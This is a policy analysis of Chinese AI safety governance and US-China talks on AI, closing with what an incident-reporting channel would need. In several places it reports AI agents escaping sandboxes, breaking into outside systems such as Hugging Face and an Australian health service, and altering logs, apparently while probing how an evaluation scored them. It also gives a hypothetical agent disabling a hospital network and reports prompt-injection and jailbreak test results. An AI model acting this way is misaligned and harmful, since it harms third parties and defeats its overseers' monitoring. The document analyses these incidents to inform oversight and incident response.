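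Chinese institutions differ in how much weight they give to loss of control. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

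### What Chinese developers promise and publish

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises similar to those of their Western competitors. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and have testers attack their models before release. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes, with some scepticism, the researcher Scott Singer's view that this showed "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States.

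The most detailed Chinese scheme for frontier risk is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines", which no model should cross, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models against the framework. None crossed a red line, but for most of them it could not rule out that they had crossed the yellow line on biological and chemical risks.

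Companies disclosed much less at the time. The July 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, compared seven developers, including China's DeepSeek and Zhipu. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The four that did not were DeepSeek, Zhipu and two American companies, Meta and xAI, so nationality explains only part of the gap in disclosure.

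In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that it said had helped to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The company limited the most sensitive functions to approved security partners and temporarily withheld the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release. However, Z.ai acknowledged that it won't be able to control how people modify the model once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

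DeepSeek has also become more outspoken. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a recent paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says Chinese frontier developers are increasingly willing to discuss governance in public, and mentions Liang and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie.

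Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a more awkward explanation for the earlier silence. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them too. A government that shared his view would see caution as necessary only after Chinese developers had caught up.

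### Outside tests of Chinese models

In the best-known government evaluation, from September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. In one test, evaluators gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions. In another test, evaluators made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

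The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, so it had an interest in these results, and the models are now well out of date. But a biased choice of questions could not easily explain differences this large. The results measure how well a model resists misuse and manipulation by other people, and provide little evidence about whether it would act against its own developer.

The Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. This matters more than it did in 2025 because capable coding models can now find real vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), security researchers were worried by June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking much cheaper, because it rivalled the agentic abilities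 of leading American models at roughly half the running cost.

Concordia AI runs its own monitor of frontier models. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, according to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the monitor shortly before, so a change in the tests may explain some of the rise.

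In the same month, Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, got round a sandbox (an isolated test environment) during cybersecurity testing, which is close to what Wang later warned about. The Straits Times describes the sandbox as belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, while The Korea Times attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American firm. Both can be right if the firm used the institute's sandbox. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Kimi K3 did not attack an outside organisation, according to both accounts. But the episode makes it harder for anyone in Beijing to regard escape from control as a purely American problem.

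### How far to believe the concern

Beijing's statements in September 2026 looked contradictory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for American laboratories to slow frontier development. In its reply on 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and the state newspaper China Daily dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit". Also on 14 September, TC260 released its third framework, which warned about self-improving AI. A day later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

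Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Her argument fits the guidance, which puts innovation first and human control close behind, and Xi's speech, in which he asked for safeguards but not for a slower pace.

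Sceptics doubt that the concern would last if it conflicted with the Communist Party's other aims. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, warns that the Party wants AI to be a source of national strength, which severely constrains what individual companies and scientists can do. It adds that parts of what the Chinese state calls AI safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes another suspicion, that China will use safety talks as cover for complaints about export controls, and concedes that this may be true. The framework lists export controls as a safety risk, which supports the suspicion.

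The rest of the framework can still be sincere. China published it in English as well as Chinese, so it was clearly writing partly for foreign readers. But the rules on agents apply to Chinese companies and cost them money, and a government interested only in appearances would have little reason to draft a mandatory standard. Officials also have reason to worry about China's own security. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

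An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that, at least before Mythos, AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but the leadership had not decided what to think of it. That assessment may be about right. Even if Beijing sincerely fears an accident, it might conceal one. Judging by China's handling of COVID-19, Schaefer expects that after a major AI incident Beijing would close off access to its models and not share what had happened.

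### The network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared three months later, gives the network's members a Chinese organisation to talk to, though it does little testing.

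China deals with some of the network's members in other ways, including a first government dialogue on AI with Britain in 2025. The association organised the first plenary session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference that July, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI has reported on a new standards group under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has also reported on the idea that countries might recognise one another's test results, which would give China part of what the network offers without membership.

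Foreign institutes have so far been able to test most leading Chinese models without Chinese cooperation because the models are open-weight and anyone can download them, as the Americans did with DeepSeek. That access depends on Chinese release policy, which is becoming more selective. In October 2026 China introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases. If more developers follow Z.ai and hold back their most capable systems for safety reasons, foreign testers will need permission to examine the models that worry them most.

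## How have the United States and China organised their official talks on AI?

The United States and China have organised official talks on AI in two ways. In May 2024, diplomats and national security staff held a single session in Geneva. Since September 2026, finance and trade officials have handled the subject alongside tariffs. In both periods, the presidents made the main commitments at summits.

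| Date and place | Who led | Subject | Form of outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Risks of advanced AI | Agreement to hold government talks | Geneva session |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center (US), Yang Tao (China) | Risks, and how each country manages them | Separate readouts | No second session |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | Nuclear weapons and military AI | Matching written statements | No AI dialogue until 2026 |
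| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Governance and misuse of AI | Agreement to open a dialogue | New York session |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Bessent and Jamieson Greer (US), He Lifeng (China) | How to communicate about AI risks | No published text | Washington summit |
| 24–25 September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Risks, benefits and incidents | Separate lists of outcomes | Further exchange due in November |
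| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human control, including in military decisions | Chinese summary, American remarks to the press | Expected meeting in Miami in December |

### Geneva, Lima and the lapse

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI two weeks after the Bletchley summit, but their officials did not meet until six months later. The United States sent Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, and Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology. China sent Yang, who headed the foreign ministry's North America department.

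Each government published its own official summary of the meeting. The Americans described an exchange on AI safety and said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and named the UN as the main channel for global governance. The two sides did not agree on a definition of a dangerous model or a date for another session.

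In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' written accounts include the commitment in nearly the same words, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently. The commitment is narrow because it doesn't cover AI that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response, although such a system could mislead the person who decides. It also probably required little change from either country, since neither is known to have wanted to automate the decision. The presidents agreed on this even though China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

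The two governments had planned a second AI session when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024. It never took place, most likely because of the change of government in Washington. Biden had two months left in office when he met Xi in Lima. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back, in January 2025, and by April the two countries had imposed tariffs of more than 100% on each other. This explanation is inferred from the timing, but it fits better than a dispute over AI safety itself, of which there is no public sign. The Geneva talks had also given both sides little reason to meet again soon, because the Americans wanted to discuss the technology and the Chinese wanted to discuss the restrictions.

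### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue during Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. The trip was the first by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Beijing soon confirmed that the dialogue would be formal and would be about governance, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reports that both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

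Specialists gave the summit mixed reviews. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain. One contributor, the sociologist Junmin Wang, thought the meeting achieved almost nothing on science and technology. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' readouts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both claimed stability, but Washington presented the summit as a set of deals and Beijing presented it as a doctrine. Her comparison wasn't about AI, but the September texts on AI show the same pattern.

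By July officials were planning AI talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. They would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relied on a Reuters report. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that Washington would tighten its controls anyway.

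The session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. He Lifeng and Bessent led it, as they do the trade talks, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one closing sentence, after a paragraph on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days after the session a commerce ministry spokesman, also in one sentence, called it the countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. They had already held AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva.

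The other details of the session come from the American side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a communication channel for incidents. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Neither Chinese account names a topic, an AI specialist or an agency that took part, so it is hard to tell whether the officials discussed AI in detail or only briefly at the end of a day on tariffs.

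### What each government wrote in September

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and he and Trump held talks at the White House on the 24th. The two governments then published separate lists of results. The White House released the American list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday the 25th. Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on Saturday. The table shows the lines on AI from both lists, with the American wording taken from a reprint, Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

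| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
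| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing |
| Position in the list | After arms control, among steps to make the world safer for Americans | Seventh of eight, between drug enforcement and giant pandas |

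The sentences on purpose and incidents are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. The differences over status and timing are small. "By November" would allow an earlier meeting, and "established" makes the Dialogue's creation sound a little more complete than "agree on the establishment".

Neither government named the officials or agencies that would run the Dialogue, said how often it would meet, or mentioned technical experts. The Chinese list has a separate item on the trade consultations, so it is unclear from the list whether the AI Dialogue will stay inside them. Neither government tied intellectual property to the Dialogue, although Asia Times had expected it to be a main subject. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other.

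China also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although a military AI accident could presumably involve both.

The only open disagreement was over the name. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". Trump posted only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and suggested that all parties discuss the matter and "seek consensus". Most likely, Xi was polite about the name and the White House recorded this as agreement. A government would be unlikely to offer to seek consensus on a term it had already adopted, and Chinese official texts have continued to use "AI".

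Trump objects to the word "artificial" because, he says, it makes the technology sound fake, and he uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people in nearly every field. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, though nobody appears to intend anything so narrow. This difference in meaning would matter more if the two governments tried to write a joint agreement, which would need one term and a definition of what it covers.

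The leaders' remarks around the summit differed more than what their officials wrote. Xi said the two countries may compete in AI but can cooperate even more, and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. After the talks, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America was at least a year ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* interpreted these remarks as a limit on what Washington would share.

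Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that Trump and Xi had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Both leaders could accept this without Trump slowing American companies or Xi giving up his complaint about chip controls.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

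Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss.

The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, but he worded it in several ways. The broadest version was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported. If a commander launched an operation and drones then selected their own targets, that would break the broadest version but could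 satisfy the last one. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it.

The Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is his usual wording, and it does not mention armed forces. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks, American or Chinese, included the military understanding.

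Bessent was probably describing something Xi said or accepted, since Beijing could easily have denied a false public account of a meeting held the day before. But Xi may have repeated only his general formula, and Bessent may have added the military detail. Or Beijing may have agreed to the detail but preferred not to publish it, which would be consistent with its refusal to endorse more specific international texts on military AI. On the public evidence, the Shenzhen understanding is much weaker than the Lima statement, even though it covers more.

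Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the missing detail is a problem because China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. Unless governments define which decisions people must make, he thought, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. American plans could also increase reliance on AI. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*). Under either country's plans, a person could approve each operation but still have little time to question it.

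Trump described the Shenzhen results more loosely. Frudd reports that he told reporters he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither government has published a list of the guardrails. Trump's tone had changed since September, but at the APEC summit itself he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He might accept an arrangement between two governments and still reject an international body.

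### The November exchange and the Miami summit

No public record confirms that the AI Dialogue held a separate session in November. The September wording on the promised exchange can be read in two ways. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the exchange to mean the meeting of Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, in which case the governments kept their promise. CBS News took it to mean a dialogue specifically on AI.

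Officials could have met without much publicity, since the New York session received only a sentence in each Chinese report. But China's commerce ministry did announce on 19 November that the new Board of Trade, which the two governments had set up to manage trade in less sensitive goods, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Ng reports that the board's agricultural working group would meet soon.

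Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting near Miami. No AI agenda for the meeting is public. Trade will probably take up much of it, because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If AI comes up, the presidents could usefully put the military understanding in writing, or at least name the officials responsible for the Dialogue.

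### What changes when finance and trade officials lead

The clearest gain from moving the talks is access to the presidents. Bessent prepared the Washington summit and spoke publicly for Trump after Shenzhen, and He Lifeng is a vice-premier who sits on the Communist Party's Politburo. No one at the Geneva talks held comparable rank. Bessent and He discussed AI on a Sunday in September, and by the end of that week their presidents had approved a Dialogue and an incident channel.

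The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chhabra and Yang. The trade officials had a deadline, because a summit was four days away, and the attack on Hugging Face had by then made AI incidents a pressing subject. Chhabra and Yang had neither advantage. Even so, the trade officials already met regularly and could discuss AI without a special agreement each time, while the Geneva officials needed a second invitation, which never came.

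Technical expertise is a weaker point. The US government's testers of frontier models work at the Commerce Department, in the centre that evaluated DeepSeek, rather than at the Treasury. Bessent has voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip policy, though The Straits Times reports that he later played them down. In China, the Cyberspace Administration and its standards committee wrote the guidance on models that escape human control, and He Lifeng's trade team has no obvious equivalent expertise. Officials can agree to a channel without understanding models in depth, but they would need that understanding to settle which behaviour by an AI agent counts as an incident, or to judge whether the other side's explanation is plausible.

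The Treasury does have some relevant experience, since it enforces sanctions and works with banks. Banks are a natural target for AI-assisted hackers, so Bessent's interest in non-state attackers is not surprising. The Geneva delegations were better suited to a technical discussion, but their talks achieved little. It would be sensible for Bessent and He to keep overall charge and leave the details to a working group from the testing and regulatory agencies. The two governments have already done something similar for farm trade.

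Military questions are harder to add to the talks. Bessent could report what the presidents said about operations without human involvement, but he has no authority over Hegseth's new command, and He Lifeng has none over the Chinese armed forces. Defence officials would have to provide any working definition of a "major military action", and they are negotiating their crisis memorandum separately.

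The greatest risk is that a trade dispute will disrupt the AI talks. In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent discussed the military understanding, sales of Nvidia chips and tighter limits on Chinese access to computing power, and called Chinese models "dangerous". The same two officials therefore handle both AI safety and the restrictions that Beijing most resents. They can trade concessions in one area for concessions in the other. This arrangement also gives China an incentive to hold back on safety until Washington relaxes its chip controls, and either side can punish the other by cancelling a session.

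The talks have so far survived one such strain, as Trump and Xi still met three days after the US Commerce Department announced further chip restrictions on 16 November. It is not known whether the restrictions affected a separate AI session. Diplomats might not have protected the AI talks any better, since China suspended the nuclear talks in 2024 over Taiwan. Moving AI to the trade negotiations may simply have exposed it to different disputes.

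The talks may also neglect AI even if the two sides do not quarrel over it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results. Trump has political reasons to do so after his party's losses in the midterm elections, particularly in farming states. Officials have until 10 January to replace or extend the truce, and they will be tempted to spend their remaining meetings on crops and tariffs.

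## What would a US-China channel for AI incidents need in order to work?

Above all, the channel would need AI companies to tell their own governments about a serious incident within hours, which neither country clearly requires yet. The two governments have so far agreed only that the channel should exist. They would also have to agree on which incidents justify a warning, and keep people on duty who can send and answer one.

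### What the two governments have left open

Each government's September text devotes one sentence to the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent added a little detail at a New York gala on 10 November. He spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, and expected each government to notify the other about incidents involving its own models. Before the September summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* had described a wider proposal, under which either side might also warn of a rogue AI system it had detected anywhere in the world, or explain an action by an autonomous system that the other could mistake for an attack.

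The Shenzhen meeting in November did not publicly settle any of this. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which events justify a warning and what a warning must disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also leave open who will staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The answer affects staffing, since counter-intelligence officers would handle a stolen model and financial regulators would handle a market crash.

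Two specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

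Under Triolo's threshold, the governments would learn of an intrusion before it did much damage, but they could have to exchange a great many notices, since agents that browse the internet may often access systems they shouldn't. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices, but the warning might arrive after the damage. The governments could use both, with technical staff exchanging routine notices of intrusions and senior officials handling the rare cases that threaten lives. Any incident near nuclear command systems would go straight to the two leaders, as Sisson recommends.

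Hacking by an AI agent could lead to a nuclear crisis. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, warns that an agent might break into networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. She notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which may include cyberattacks.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

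The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how long it can take to discover that an AI agent was responsible. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have asked Washington for an explanation long before 20 July. American officials could have consulted OpenAI and then sincerely but wrongly denied any involvement. A security service that found hundreds of coordinated intruders in its network would also have been unlikely to guess their motive. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

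In the Australian case, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the country's public health insurance system, during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June. OpenAI told EconoTimes that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The order of events in VOA's account suggests that Australia first discussed the breach publicly after the detailed reports on Hugging Face in late August, at least eight weeks after it happened. The government may have been told privately before then. But Al-Sayed writes that some of the recent intrusions became known only because the companies reported themselves, so a government may depend on a foreign company to tell it about an incident.

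Australia is an American ally, and the breach apparently did little harm. A similar delay would be far more dangerous between the United States and China, whose security services already suspect each other of hacking.

### A hospital network goes down

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that governments should work them out before the lack of them does harm. Chan's hospital scenario is milder, but it tests every part of the channel. Suppose an American company is training an agent to find security flaws, and the agent gets out of its test environment and disables the network of a hospital group in Chengdu, China.

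The hospital detects the problem first, at night, when doctors can't open patients' records. Its engineers trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States and see what looks like a foreign attack. The company may notice nothing, because its monitoring shows an agent doing security work, as instructed. The agent may also have altered its logs, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Detection can therefore fail even when both sides are watching, because the people who could find the cause don't know about the harm.

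Some hours later, an engineer at the company spots the outgoing traffic and stops the agent. The company must decide whether to report the incident, and to whom. Its lawyers will want to be certain of the facts before it admits to breaking into a Chinese hospital. The decision could easily take days because there is no federal deadline for reporting, and it is probably the weakest step in the process.

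Once the company has reported, American officials have to establish whether the agent acted by itself or someone had hijacked it. They also have to find out whether an American intelligence agency was working against the same network, which very few people would be cleared to know. If they wait until they are certain, the warning will be late, but if they send it sooner, they may have to correct it. Meanwhile, Chinese officials are making their own assessment with less information and may already be preparing to retaliate.

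A useful warning would be short. It would name the affected network, say that the government did not order the intrusion and that the company has stopped the agent, and list the addresses the agent operated from so that the hospital can block them. The warning could fail in Washington if officials judged that the outage fell below the threshold. It could also fail in Beijing, where He Lifeng's trade team runs the Dialogue, because a trade official who received the message overnight might not pass it on before the security services acted.

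Beijing should reply at once, even if only to confirm that the message has arrived. In a fuller reply, Beijing would say whether the intrusion has really ended, because another copy of the agent might still be running. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, calls an AI hotline "a step in the right direction", as quoted by The Straits Times, but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. According to EconoTimes' summary, he thinks the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. In Chengdu, China could therefore receive an accurate warning and retaliate anyway.

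If the agent instead ran on a Chinese open-weight model and the hospital were in Ohio, the developer would have no logs from a copy running on someone else's computers, and Beijing might know of nothing to report. Washington would have to start by asking. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, with an agreed deadline for at least a provisional answer. The Hugging Face case also supports this, since the victim knew of the attack days before OpenAI understood its own part in it.

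### Why domestic reporting has to come first

A government can't share information about AI incidents that its companies haven't given it. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* similarly argued in October that leading developers in both countries were not providing the information the channel would need.

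| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No specific duty on AI companies | None | Washington depends on voluntary reports |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Reports go to the state, not the federal government |
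| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | Operators of networks | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most others | They are written mainly for the network that suffers the incident |

California's usual deadline is too slow for a crisis. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) also argues that no public body has the power to act on the reports. The injury condition could matter more, because the Australian breach hurt nobody and a company might reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report something similar.

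Washington has begun to fill the gap, but without binding rules. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord doesn't require the companies to notify a regulator and sets no deadline for reports. They also note that two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for the government to collect reports of breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulator, so other agencies or Congress would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

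China requires faster reporting than the United States, and its government can put more pressure on companies. In the Chengdu case, the hospital would have to report within hours. But the rules do not clearly require a report from a Chinese developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network, which is the report an American hospital would need. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Cyberspace Administration has recently required companies to control their models' behaviour, make models traceable and protect against loss of control. These duties should help a developer detect an incident, but that does not mean the developer will report it.

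Both governments would also need staff who can understand an incident report. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. In China, Lee and Hedlin find that many of the best technical people work at private research institutes, which can't demand a company's internal records. Lee and Hedlin want the Cyberspace Administration to set the reporting rules and technical bodies to develop the tests.

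The simplest remedy would be to require a company to send one national office a short preliminary report within a day of discovering that its agent has entered an outside system without permission. The requirement would apply even if no one was hurt. Companies would object to reporting before they know the facts, so the law would have to let them correct a first report without penalty.

### What earlier crisis lines show

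The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The Moscow-Washington hotline was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, and each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

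Johnson's message explained a visible and alarming event before the other side drew its own conclusion, which is what an AI warning should do. But Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and why, while OpenAI could not have told the White House as much about its own agents in July 2026.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other, and some had collided. The two governments agreed on rules for manoeuvring at close quarters, on signals and on advance notice of dangerous exercises. Their navies reported incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them, even when relations were bad in the early 1980s. Naval officers ran these meetings, which helped because they could discuss a near-collision as a matter of seamanship. The AI channel will probably need a similar annual review,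 run by engineers who can ask why a warning was late.

Al-Sayed examines a third precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centres work around the clock and send standard messages, mostly about arms control treaties. She thinks drafting standard messages for AI could push governments to settle technical and procedural questions they have so far avoided. But the centres were built for governments to report on their own weapons, while private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. She therefore considers the model pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them to account.

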